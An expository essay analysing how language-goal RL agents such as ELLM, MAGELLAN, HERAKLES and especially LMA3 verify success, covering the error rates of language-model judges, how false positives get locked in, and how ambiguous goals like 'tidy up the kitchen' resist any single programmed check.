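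A learned captioner has a larger vocabulary, but it describes only the change from one step to the next, so a goal such as "drink water, then chop grass" never appears in a single caption. Extending the vocabulary also requires human labels, and Du and colleagues concede that in some environments this may be more work than writing a reward function by hand.

#### When the check is right and the goal is doubtful

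In Housekeep, ELLM's other environment, a simulated robot tidies a room with five misplaced objects. A language model answers yes or no to whether each object belongs in each possible place, and the simulator's sensor reports where the robot puts things. Matching goals to captions is easy because both can use the same names for objects and places.

The errors came from the goals. The experimenters scored the robot against places that crowd workers had chosen, so the task was assigned. Across four rooms, the language model's answers matched between 50% and 88% of those places. ELLM did better than the other methods in three of the four rooms, with the largest advantage in the two where the model's answers were most accurate. Some of the model's answers that counted as errors were reasonable, such as suggesting the living-room table for a vase. The checker would have correctly rewarded a robot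 for putting the vase there, because that was its goal, but the robot would have earned no credit for tidying.

### Success from the environment's code in 2025

Some later agents with language goals still use the environment's code to determine success, rather than a looser check. Two examples are MAGELLAN and HERAKLES, both from 2025 and by overlapping teams.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-only environment based on IMAGINE's Playground. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene. An instruction consists of one of two verbs and one of 25 targets, and each of the four objects in the scene has 25 possibilities, which gives 2 × 25⁵, or about 19.5 million goals. But there are only 2 × 25 = 50 different instructions, and a programmer can write a few rules to check them all.

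MAGELLAN depends on those rules being right. In the experiments, 80% of the goals were impossible, such as growing a desk, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest skill. If the agent drew its goals evenly and a fallible judge passed 1% of attempts at impossible goals, false successes would make up 0.8% of all attempts, while real successes at growing a carnivore could make up at most 0.1%. With the exact check, MAGELLAN learned to avoid most impossible goals. Among the methods that did not use human-made groupings of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category.

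*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) also uses Crafter, with 17 goals. A language model breaks a goal into simpler ones, and a small neural network carries those out. The game's code returns the reward at every step. For "collect stone", the agent must have a wooden pickaxe, a condition ELLM's captioner did not check. Once the small network reaches a goal reliably, the language model can use it as a skill. A false success would therefore hurt the agent on other goals too, by giving the language model a skill that doesn't work.

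HERAKLES also handles paraphrases differently. When Carta and colleagues replaced the verbs in the goals with synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", the agent's score fell from 39.1 to 32.8. They had decided beforehand which original goal each paraphrase stood for, so only the agent had to interpret the new wording, and they could even use "acquire" for both "collect" and "make". This works when people supply the goals. Carta and colleagues assume that another mechanism has already produced the goals and their reward functions, and they list the externally provided goal space as a limitation. To remove it, they propose combining HERAKLES with systems that generate their own goals, including some in which a language model also creates the reward function.

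## LMA3: one language model invents the goals and judges them

In LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), which Colas and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model invents the agent's goals, describes what the agent did and decides whether it succeeded. The goals don't come from a fixed list, and the descriptions aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. Colas and colleagues also trained a second agent in the same simulated kitchen with a programmed checker and 69 hand-coded goals, so we can compare the two kinds of checker in one environment.

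CookingWorld is a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step the agent picks one of 30 to 50 available commands, such as "take knife" or "cook carrot in stove". Every episode starts from the same state, and the same commands always have the same effects, so the policy can be very simple. The agent keeps a dictionary that pairs each goal with a sequence of actions, which it replays to pursue the goal. Colas and colleagues chose this method to limit costs, but the experiments still took 550,000 calls to the language model and cost about $4,400.

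### One model in three roles

All three roles go to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with different instructions for each.

As the goal generator, the model reads a log of the previous episode and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It writes a new goal and splits it into two to four goals from the list. For example, it split "rearrange the yellow apple and yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard" into picking up each item and putting each one in the cupboard. The agent then replays the stored sequences for these subgoals in order. One time in five it cuts the last sequence short, and it fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has rarely tried. The agent uses the goal generator only after 4,000 episodes. Until then, it practises goals drawn at random from those it has already recorded.

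After each episode, the model acts as the relabeler. It reads the log and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which the agent achieved each one. The list can include goals the agent wasn't pursuing. This is hindsight relabelling in free text, and it replaces the social partner used in IMAGINE and the ScienceWorld agents.

The third role is the judge, which the paper calls the reward function. It receives the log and a list of goals, and outputs whether each goal was achieved and, if so, at which step. The list contains the main goal, its subgoals and all the relabeler's descriptions, so one episode can require up to 15 verdicts. Colas and colleagues had the judge check the relabeler's descriptions because the relabeler might describe things that never happened.

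The roles also differ in temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. The goal generator and the relabeler run at 0.9, which gives varied answers. The judge runs at 0, so it should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time.

### What the judge reads

The judge receives only the numbered log of the agent's commands and the game's replies, such as "You roast the white onion with the oven," and not the simulator's record of the kitchen. Its prompt also contains two sample logs with ten goals and a reasoned answer for each. Some of these goals are included as examples of when to answer no. The answer for "Cook an omelet" is no because the game has no omelets, and the answer for "achieved goal: do xx" is no because the goal makes no sense. IMAGINE's classifier had no comparable training on impossible goals.

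The judge reads the whole log, so it can check goals that depend on more than one moment. For example, ELLM's captioner could not have confirmed "roast two ingredients in the oven", which requires counting, or "bring the onion to the counter after you've opened and closed the dishwasher", which requires checking the order of events.

CookingWorld also suits a language-model judge because most outcomes appear in plain words in the game's replies. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports that on one assigned task, such a judge accepted 40% of the changes that had made the agent's work worse. On another, the agent had to produce a web form that met five requirements, which the judge could check by reading the form, and the judge correctly rejected edits that added nothing. The same difference should appear when agents set their own goals, so we can expect LMA3's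 judge to do well on "roast the onion" and less well on goals whose outcome isn't explicit in the log. Some of LMA3's goals, such as "waste food", are also ambiguous.

### Nine thousand goals against 69

LMA3 recorded about 9,000 distinct goals over 10,000 episodes, while the agent with the programmed checker could record at most 69. Many of LMA3's goals, such as "refrigerate the yellow apple", use words that don't occur in the game. Others refer to categories ("put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard") or combine several actions.

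Much of this variety came from a little human advice. When Colas and colleagues replaced the simple examples in the relabeler's prompt ("roast a white onion") with more elaborate ones ("slice and cook an orange ingredient"), the agent recorded more kinds of goals, and more abstract ones. The goal generator added less variety, as its complex goals were nearly all recipes. The paper attributes this to the narrow environment, which is a single kitchen.

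The figure of 9,000 overstates how many skills the agent has, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two goals. False descriptions may also make up a larger share of the distinct goals than of all the descriptions the judge accepted. A correct description like "pick up the knife" probably recurs in hundreds of episodes but counts only once, while a mistaken one can be new each time and add another goal to the count.

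Hard-coded tests give a firmer result on the 69 goals. Colas and colleagues made the list by combining the game's actions with the objects they apply to ("slice the red apple", "open the fridge") and adding a recipe from a cookbook in the kitchen. The baseline agent, trained on exactly these goals, ended with a success rate of 1.00. LMA3 had no access to the list but still learned to reach a large fraction of the goals. The researchers then ran the oracle relabeler, the code that recognises the 69 goals, over every action sequence in LMA3's memory and added the correct label wherever a sequence achieved one of them. With no further practice, LMA3's success rate rose to 0.98.

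LMA3's score of 0.98 is impressive for an agent with no hand-coded goals, since it missed only one or two of the 69. But the score counts a goal if the agent achieved it at any point, whatever label the agent gave. A sequence recorded as "prepare a snack" would count towards "pick up the green apple" if it included picking up the apple. The score before the oracle's sweep was lower, and it is better evidence about the labels. Colas and colleagues say the gap arose because LMA3 sometimes failed to label these goals properly and described other things it had done instead. Wrong and missing labels would both lower that score, and the paper does not separate the two.

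For the thousands of goals outside the list, no programmed test exists, and everything depends on the judge.

### How much a "yes" is worth

Colas and colleagues tested the judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with human labels on 100 attempts. The humans labeled 56 of the attempts successes and 44 failures.

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Real success (56 attempts) | 91% | 9% |
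| Real failure (44 attempts) | 9% | 91% |

These are good results for a general-purpose model from early 2023 that had no training on this game. But the false-positive rate is based on only 44 attempts, four of which were false positives. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the true rate could be less than half the reported figure or more than twice as high.

For an agent that learns from the judge's verdicts, what matters is how likely a yes is to be right. As with the sliced potato at the start, that depends on how often the agent succeeds. With p again as the true success rate, α as the false-positive rate and β as the false-negative rate,

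share of accepted attempts that are real successes = p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

With α and β both at 9%, if half of all attempts succeed, accepted successes make up 45.5% of all attempts and accepted failures make up 4.5%, so 91% of accepted attempts are real successes. If only 5% of attempts succeed, accepted successes fall to 4.55% of all attempts and accepted failures rise to 8.55%, so only about 35% of accepted attempts are real successes. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second there are 19 failures for every success, which gives the judge more chances to accept a failure.

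The next table repeats this calculation for other success rates and for false-positive rates at both ends of the confidence interval, with β held at 9%.

| Attempts that really succeed | Accepted attempts that are real, if α = 4% | If α = 9% | If α = 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 91% | 81% |
| 20% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 54% | 35% | 19% |
| 1% | 19% | 9% | 4% |

LMA3 probably moves between these rows within a single episode. The relabeler writes its descriptions from the log, so most of them should be true, and a yes from the judge is then very likely to be right. A yes is least reliable for the most ambitious newly invented goals. For example, "Serve a meal consisting of a roasted sliced yellow potato and a fried diced green apple" succeeds only if a chain of sequences works, and the agent has never tried that chain before. The paper does not break down the 100 labelled attempts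 by kind of goal, so α might also be higher for these goals.

#### Would a newer judge solve this?

The best measurements of newer judges come from tasks that people assigned to web agents. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 attempts at tasks such as finding a phone in online classified ads and making an offer. They report precision, the share that the formula above calculates. Their best language-model judge reached about 70%. The programmed checks that came with the tasks reached 84% but missed 44% of the successes. When a second expert labelled some of the same attempts, the two agreed on success 89% of the time, so some of the measured error in such studies is disagreement between people.

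Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested more recent models on 292 attempts from this benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a precision of 89% but recognised only 54% of the successes. GPT-5.6 with reasoning reached 81% and recognised 65%. These percentages fit a sample of 92 successes and 200 failures, in which Opus 5.5 accepted six failures (3%) and GPT-5.6 accepted 14 (7%). For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, the formula with these rates gives a precision of only about 49% for Opus 5.5 and 33% for GPT-5.6.

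Web tasks are longer and messier than frying a potato, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes in CookingWorld than gpt-3.5-turbo did. But the same calculation applies whoever chose the goal. If an agent practises goals that it reaches one time in 20, the judge's false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.5% before 90% of the rewards go to attempts that reached the goal.

### When one model checks its own descriptions

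The judge's double check on the relabeler works best if the two roles make different mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the relabeler's descriptions are false. If the judge passed 9% of these and 91% of the true ones, only about 1% of the accepted descriptions would be false. But the judge is the same model reading the same log, and it may misread the same line the same way. If it passed half of the false descriptions instead of 9%, about 6% of the accepted ones would be false. Colas and colleagues report one error rate for all goals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

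*Verification Mirage* (2026) suggests that the second case deserves attention. The study tested whether language models that can read images would accept wrong answers to medical questions, written by six different models. Each verifier saw each answer in a fresh context that didn't identify which model had written it, but was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. LMA3's judge is in a similar position, since it receives the relabeler's descriptions in a new prompt. People assigned the medical questions, which involve images rather than a game log, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the kitchen.

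A natural remedy is to have a second model check the first. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed attempts at assigned tasks in much the same way as LMA3, but one model writes the new description and a model from another developer checks it. The checking model is told that it is an independent second opinion and should accept a description only if the log clearly supports every claim. This should help, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how independent the check can be. The overlap was larger between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were more accurate individually.

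### How a false success can displace a real one

The relabeler has another weakness, and it is visible in the paper's own prompts. Colas and colleagues gave the relabeler two sample logs with ten goals, to show what good descriptions look like. Three of the ten contain a mistake:

- In one log, the agent picks up a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. The sample answer dates "find a knife and use it to cut a potato" to step 84, although the reasoning printed above it gives step 85.
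- The same answer dates "find the pantry" to step 84, although the agent entered the pantry at step 82.
- In the other log, the agent slices a bell pepper at step 52 and roasts an onion at step 53. The sample answer includes "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper", which gets the order backwards.

The judge's prompt uses the same two logs, and all ten of its sample answers are correct, so the judge had better examples to follow than the relabeler. The paper reports how often the judge was wrong about whether the agent reached a goal, but not how accurate its timestamps were.

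Timestamps matter because the agent learns by storing the actions from the start of the episode up to the step where the relabeler marks the goal as achieved. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter of the two. Colas and colleagues do not discuss how these rules handle mistakes, so the two problems that follow are inferences from the design, not measured results.

The first problem is that a timestamp can cut an attempt in the wrong place. A late timestamp only adds a few unnecessary actions at the end, but an early one can remove the action that achieved the goal. In the potato example, the stored sequence would stop at step 84, and an agent replaying it would end up holding a knife and a whole potato. The judge also gives a step for each goal it accepts. Comparing that step with the timestamp would expose some of these errors, but the paper does not describe this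 comparison.

The second problem comes from keeping the shortest sequence. Suppose the quickest way to slice the yellow potato takes four actions: open the drawer, take the knife, take the potato and slice it. If a timestamp is one step early, the agent stores only the first three. No correct sequence is shorter than four actions, so none can replace the faulty one, even if the agent slices the potato in many later episodes. The judge can cause the same problem by wrongly accepting an attempt shorter than any real solution. Not finishing a task usually takes fewer steps than finishing it, so the rule tends to favour such mistakes. The agent runs thousands of episodes, and a single mistake of this kind leaves a goal with a faulty sequence permanently.

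False negatives do much less damage than false positives, even though the reported error rate is 9% for both. If the judge wrongly rejects a description of something the agent did, the agent loses one example, and it will probably do the same thing again in another episode.

A similar problem occurs in evolutionary computation. MAP-Elites is an algorithm that searches for many types of behaviour and keeps the best solution it has found for each. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, point out that if a poor solution gets a high score by chance, the algorithm keeps it and may never replace it. Their version stores up to 50 solutions for each type, and every new solution replaces one of them at random. A solution survives in the long run only if its variants keep being assigned to the same type. In simulated tasks that included controlling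 a six-legged robot, this made the algorithm much less sensitive to errors in classifying solutions by type.

LMA3 could likewise keep several sequences for each goal instead of only the shortest, so that a single early timestamp would not exclude every correct sequence. This would help less with the judge's mistakes. In the experiments by Flageat and Cully, the errors were random, so a solution that scored well by luck was unlikely to do so again. In CookingWorld, the same actions produce the same log, and a judge at temperature 0 that has misread a log will probably misread it again. Finding these mistakes requires a different judge, a person or a programmed test.

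### The same judge scores the final evaluation

Colas and colleagues also tested how well the agents had mastered the goals they had invented. For each agent, they drew 200 goals at random from all those it had recorded, and another 200 from those that no other agent had recorded. The agent attempted each goal, and the judge that had supplied the rewards during training decided whether it succeeded.

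This evaluation can detect some of the errors in the agent's dictionary, but it is least able to detect those the judge caused. If an early timestamp has cut off the slicing, the new log shows a whole potato, and the judge will probably reject the sequence. But if the judge wrongly accepted a sequence during training because it misinterpreted the goal or the log, the agent replays the same actions at the evaluation, the judge reads much the same text, and the false success counts as a mastered skill.

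There is a standard way to correct a success rate for a judge's errors. If r is the rate that the judge reports, the true rate is

(r − α) / (1 − α − β)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which comes from medical screening, and shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. With LMA3's error rates, the formula corrects a reported success rate of 20% to 13%, and 80% to 87%. The raw score is too high for agents that succeed less than half the time and too low for those that succeed more often.

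The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the attempts being scored as on the labelled ones. This is doubtful for LMA3's mastered goals, because the agent is replaying sequences that the judge has already passed. The remaining failures are therefore largely the kind that this judge mistakes for successes. Its false-positive rate on them could be far above 9%, in which case the formula would raise a score of 80% when it should lower it.

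The judge's errors may also distort comparisons between versions of LMA3. With the elaborate examples in its prompt, the relabeler produces more goals that combine several actions, and these may be harder to judge than "open the fridge". Colas and colleagues measured only one set of error rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one set to two models can systematically distort the comparison if the judge makes different errors on each.

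A small number of human labels on the mastered goals would show how often the agent had really achieved them. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge that passes 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, about 200 labelled examples can be enough to estimate the true success rate to within a range of ten percentage points. For LMA3, those labels would have to come from replays of sequences that the judge has already accepted.

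## "Tidy up the kitchen": what a free-text goal leaves undecided

LMA3's judge returns a verdict on any goal that fits in a sentence. Two people who watch an agent try to "pick up the knife" will almost always agree on whether it succeeded. But if the goal is "tidy up the kitchen", they can notice the same things and still disagree, because the wording doesn't specify how tidy the kitchen must be or which objects count.

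For checking purposes, a goal is ambiguous if it can reasonably be read as either of two tests and some possible attempt would pass one but fail the other. This depends on the environment as well as the wording. "Cook two red ingredients", one of LMA3's goals, could mean exactly two or at least two. But CookingWorld's kitchen has only two red ingredients, an apple and a potato, so every attempt gets the same result under both readings.

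### Five kinds of ambiguity

A goal has a *vague threshold* if one of its words is a matter of degree and nothing specifies how much is enough. The judge's prompt in LMA3 includes the sample goal "cook several ingredients", with a log in which the agent cooks an onion, then a carrot, then a bell pepper. In the sample answer, "several" means at least two, so the agent succeeds when it cooks the carrot. Someone who takes "several" to mean three or more would judge an attempt that stopped after the carrot to be a failure.

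The *reference* of a goal is open if its words could refer to different objects. Colas and colleagues list "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish" among the goals LMA3 discovered. The kitchen holds seven ingredients, and their hand-coded goals name seven, only two of which are potatoes. Either the goal is impossible, or "types" means something like raw, sliced and fried.

A goal can also be unclear about time. Some goals require a condition to hold at one moment, and others require it to hold at the end of the attempt. Suppose the goal is "waste food", and the agent drops an apple in the trash can at step 10, takes it out at step 12 and eats it. The agent wasted food for two steps, but no food is wasted at the end. The goal "use the oven for the second time" is about an event, but it leaves open when the counting starts. Its sample log begins at step 52, so a reader can't tell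 whether the agent had used the oven before then.

A free-text goal can leave unclear whether the *result* is enough by itself or counts only if the agent achieves it by a certain *method*. "Tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" names a method. One reader will take putting the knife away to be the whole task, and another will expect a tidy kitchen as well. If the knife is already in the drawer when the episode starts, it is also unclear whether an agent that does nothing has succeeded.

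Finally, a *knowledge goal* depends on what the agent knows, so one attempt can succeed and another fail even if both leave the world in the same state. One example in the relabeler's prompt is "Find out whether the keyholder has something on it". In the sample log, the agent walks into a corridor, the game prints that the key holder has nothing on it, and the sample answer marks the goal as achieved. This is a fair test of whether the information reached the agent, but it is harder to say whether the agent then knows it, because LMA3's policy replays stored actions regardless of what the game prints. The goal also seems to require that the agent didn't already know the answer, so an agent with a memory could achieve it only once in a world that starts every episode in the same state.

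Knowledge goals seem harder to judge than goals about the world. *EVIDENT* (2026) tests agents that operate graphical interfaces on assigned tasks, and scores task completion separately from whether the result rested on evidence. On a sample of 126 attempts, people and language-model judges rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about the evidence.

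### One attempt and three checks

Suppose an episode starts with a knife and a red apple on the counter, a yellow potato on a dining chair and parsley in the fridge. The agent has set itself the goal "tidy up the kitchen". It opens the cutlery drawer, puts the knife in it and does nothing else of note, so the potato is still on the chair when the episode ends.

Three programmers might write three different checks for "tidy up the kitchen". Each check receives the location of every item at the start and end.

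```python
USUAL_PLACE = {"knife": "cutlery drawer", "red apple": "counter",
               "yellow potato": "kitchen cupboard", "parsley": "fridge"}
SURFACES = {"counter", "dining chair"}

def knife_away(start, end):
    return end["knife"] == "cutlery drawer"

def all_in_place(start, end):
    return all(end[item] == USUAL_PLACE[item] for item in end)

def less_clutter(start, end):
    def lying_out(kitchen):
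        return sum(place in SURFACES for place in kitchen.values())
    return lying_out(end) < lying_out(start)
```

The first check passes the attempt because the knife is in the drawer. The second fails it because the potato belongs in the cupboard and is still out. The third passes it because three items were lying out at the start (knife, apple and potato) and only two are at the end. The checks disagree in other ways on other attempts.

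| What the agent does | Knife in drawer | Everything in its usual place | Fewer items lying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the knife in the drawer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Puts the knife in the drawer and leaves the parsley on the counter | Yes | No | No |
| Puts the potato in the cupboard and leaves the knife out | No | No | Yes |
| Puts both the knife and the potato away | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds both already put away and does nothing | Yes | Yes | No |

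The three functions give different results because each programmer answered the open questions differently, not because any of them has a bug. The last check measures a change, so it can never pass an agent that starts in a tidy kitchen. It would also pass an agent that threw the knife, the apple and the potato into the trash can.

Checking that objects are in their usual places seems closest to what people mean by tidying, but it requires a list of those places. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), which includes an assigned task called "Tidy the room", a stored "household memory" specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. The robot must also leave alone any object that is already in the right place. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) adds a personal preference to each household task. For tidying a table, the default preference is that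 everything should lie flat rather than in a stack, so a neat pile of books fails even though it would satisfy many people.

Nobody gave LMA3 a list of each object's usual place, and guessing one from the environment, for example by using starting positions, can go wrong. When LMA3 completes the kitchen's recipe, it opens the cupboard and takes the knife, which suggests that the knife starts there. A check built from starting positions would then reject an agent that put the knife in the cutlery drawer, even though LMA3's own goal requires it to go there.

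### Settling the question once, or every time

Whoever writes a goal grammar settles these ambiguities in advance, and the code applies the same answers to every attempt. The 69 hand-coded goals for CookingWorld include "cook the red apple" as well as "fry", "grill" and "roast the red apple", so somebody had to decide whether frying the apple also counts as cooking it. Two systems described earlier differ on when a goal must hold. IMAGINE's partner describes only the final state, so an agent that picks up the red cat and drops it again is not credited with grasping it. The social peer in ScienceWorld names goals that the agent reached at any point. IMAGINE's rule departs from ordinary usage, since most people would say the agent did grasp the cat, but it is applied consistently.

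Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) had to make many such decisions in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated the descriptions by hand into programs that could score a player's actions. The programming language includes terms for order and duration, so a translator has to decide, for example, whether a condition must hold once or until something else happens. They kept 98 games, dropping six as unclear or under-specified and two as too complex. They dropped few games, but they had asked for games with a scoring system, which favours goals that a program can check. They acknowledge that their translations may be arbitrary and that a vague description can fit several programs.

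A language-model judge decides what the goal leaves open again at every attempt, and its decision may change. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of 50 comparisons between two answers, at temperature 0 and with identical inputs. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times for 80% of the comparisons. On the other 20%, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran judges at a higher temperature, repeated runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time, and different judges agreed 76% of the time.

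In LMA3, an inconsistent judge can favour the most generous reading of a goal, because the agent stores a sequence of actions after a single "yes". Suppose the agent puts the knife away but leaves the rest of the mess, and the judge accepts three in ten such attempts, depending on the details of the log. If these verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten such attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A later attempt that tidies the whole kitchen would be longer, so it would not replace the stored one.

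### Errors and differences of reading

Reasonable tests also make it possible to separate errors from differences of reading, which an accuracy figure mixes together. A verdict is an *error* if it conflicts with every reasonable test for the goal. It reflects a *difference of reading* if it agrees with at least one reasonable test and conflicts with another. For example, a judge that rejects the attempt above because the knife is still on the counter has misread the log, while a judge that rejects it because of the potato on the chair has applied a stricter standard than some people would.

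In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) report a clear error by Claude Haiku 4.5 on a medical criterion that required a response not to ask the user any follow-up questions. The response consisted entirely of follow-up questions, and the model correctly explained that it should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. LMA3's relabeler prompt also contains an error not described earlier. Its sample reasoning for "use the oven for the second time" counts a step at which the agent used the stove.

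Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with a single human label for each attempt, which hides differences in how people interpret the goal. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace variation in human ratings to three sources: differences in how people interpret the task, lapses of attention, and being forced to choose one option when more than one seems reasonable. They propose measuring the third by letting raters select both "yes" and "no".

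Leaving lapses of attention aside, the share of raters who tick "yes" on a forced choice is

share who accept only "yes" + share who accept both × chance that someone who accepts both ticks "yes"

Suppose 20% of raters think the kitchen is clearly tidy, 30% think it clearly isn't, and 50% would accept either verdict. If that last group ticks "yes" 80% of the time, "yes" gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the answers and becomes the majority label. If they tick "yes" only 20% of the time, "yes" gets 30% and the label is "no". The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but a judge that answers "yes" counts as right only in the first. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by standard methods performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by methods that allow for several reasonable answers.

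#### What human disagreement does to accuracy

Even when people watch an agent carry out an assigned task, they don't always agree on whether it succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 attempts at tasks on a phone, with two to four students per attempt. Two students labelling the same attempt agreed 88.4% of the time.

This limits how often any judge can agree with an individual rater. If a share q of people would say "yes" to an attempt, two people chosen at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A judge does best by giving the majority's verdict, which matches a random person with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger. If all attempts were equally contested, pairwise agreement of 88.4% would mean a judge could match an individual rater at most about 94% of the time. If people were unanimous on most attempts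 and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 88.4%. The annotators discussed their disagreements and settled on a final label. A judge could in principle match that label every time, but on contested attempts it would be matching whichever interpretation prevailed in the discussion.

Judges already come close to this range on some tasks. In *iOSWorld* (2026), also about phone agents, a judge with a rubric agreed with people on 89% of tasks. In *How2Everything* (2026), people and judges decided whether sets of instructions contained a critical failure, using the same 200 examples. GPT-5 matched the majority of the annotators 83.0% of the time, while individual annotators matched the others between 84.7% and 88.5% of the time. Most of GPT-5's apparent error rate of 17% is therefore within the level of disagreement between people. Annotators agreed less often when they also had to agree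 on where the first failure occurred. LMA3's judge must similarly give the step at which the agent reached each goal.

Agreement between people and language-model judges varies much more when the criterion is subjective. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had both compare research plans. They agreed 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. The models were also stricter about individual requirements. When people marked one as satisfied, the models agreed only 22–49% of the time, probably because people and models treated partial fulfilment differently, a problem that a half-tidy kitchen also raises.

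These figures all come from assigned tasks and would differ in another environment. The same limit applies to self-set goals, where it is harder to get around. If people disagree about whether a robot has tidied up as asked, they can ask the person who made the request what they meant. When LMA3 takes its goal from a description of an earlier attempt, there is no fuller intention to ask about. "Tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" may be a fair description of an agent that put a knife away, but when the agent later adopts that sentence as a goal, people may expect it to do more than that.

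### What a rubric can and cannot fix

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge receives along with the goal. Google DeepMind gives one to the judge of its game-playing agent SIMA 2. A rubric for "tidy up the kitchen" could require that no cutlery is left out, that food other than fruit is put away, and that the agent has made no new mess. The judge would then have to fail the attempt with the potato on the chair.

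Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured which changes to a rubric bring a model judge's scores closer to people's. They used two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to score school essays and answers to instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put all the items in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Examples and added context generally helped GPT-4o on the essays. For word choice in one set of essays, τ rose from 0.44 to 0.55 when the researchers added both and asked about each criterion separately. The models also tended to agree more with people on items where the human raters agreed with each other.

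Splitting a judgement into parts did not always help. On the instruction task, GPT-4o reached a τ of 0.54 with a single overall score. With a list of yes-or-no questions, it reached 0.46 when it answered each question in a separate call and only 0.17 when it answered them all in one call, where it leaned heavily towards "yes". LMA3's judge also answers a list of yes-or-no questions in one prompt, so it may have the same tendency, although Colas and colleagues measured equal rates of false positives and false negatives.

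Splitting a goal into narrow criteria also leaves the problem of combining the verdicts. *ShellBench* (2026) uses GPT-6.1 Sol to score everyday computer tasks against narrowly worded criteria. The judge agreed with human annotators on 250 of 278 decisions (89.9%). It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed. *ShellBench* warns that this result for single criteria does not establish accuracy for whole tasks. If a goal had five criteria and the judge had an independent 90% chance of being right about each, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

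A designer might instead try to improve the rubric without human labels, by clarifying the criteria on which several judges disagree. Han and Kim tested this with five judges from three companies. A language model rewrote the most disputed parts of each rubric, and a control condition applied the same kind of rewriting to other parts. On a set of news summaries, the targeted edits raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

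According to Han and Kim, the editing model can detect that a criterion is ambiguous but has no information about which reading the human annotators intended. In the kitchen example, five judges might disagree about the apple on the counter. If an editing model added "nothing may remain on the counter", all five would fail the attempt. The judges would then agree, but their verdict would be wrong for anyone who keeps fruit on the counter. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear criteria, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria mean.

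No general rubric may be able to settle some disagreements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed why doctors disagree when they grade medical answers from language models. About 82% of the variation came from the individual case, and the choice of rubric criterion explained little. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the case involved uncertainty that more information could have reduced, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. A kitchen is simpler than a medical consultation, but a rubric written in advance may still omit the object that people disagree about.

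A person can't write a rubric for each of 9,000 self-set goals, so a language model would have to write most of them. If it wrote each rubric before the first attempt and reused it every time, the interpretation of the goal would stay the same across attempts and couldn't shift to fit what the agent did. The interpretation might still be one that few people share, so people would need to review a sample of the rubrics.

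### Goals that people recognise but cannot define

The case for free text is that many goals people care about have no agreed formal test. Davidson and colleagues, who argue for representing goals as programs, concede that it isn't obvious how to write one for "I want to do well in school". They suggest using a probability distribution over several programs. For the kitchen, each of the three checks could have a weight, and the agent's reward would be the total weight of the checks it passes. This would make the uncertainty explicit, but somebody would still have to choose the programs and the weights.

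Colas and colleagues argue more broadly for language, because most human goals, such as finishing college or learning the piano, come from other people, and an agent that learns alone is unlikely to arrive at goals that people value. A language model trained on a great deal of text about how people live may recognise a tidy kitchen more reliably than any of the three functions above, much as a person can recognise one without being able to define it. Restricting the agent to goals with an exact test would exclude "tidy up the kitchen" or replace it with "put the knife in the drawer".

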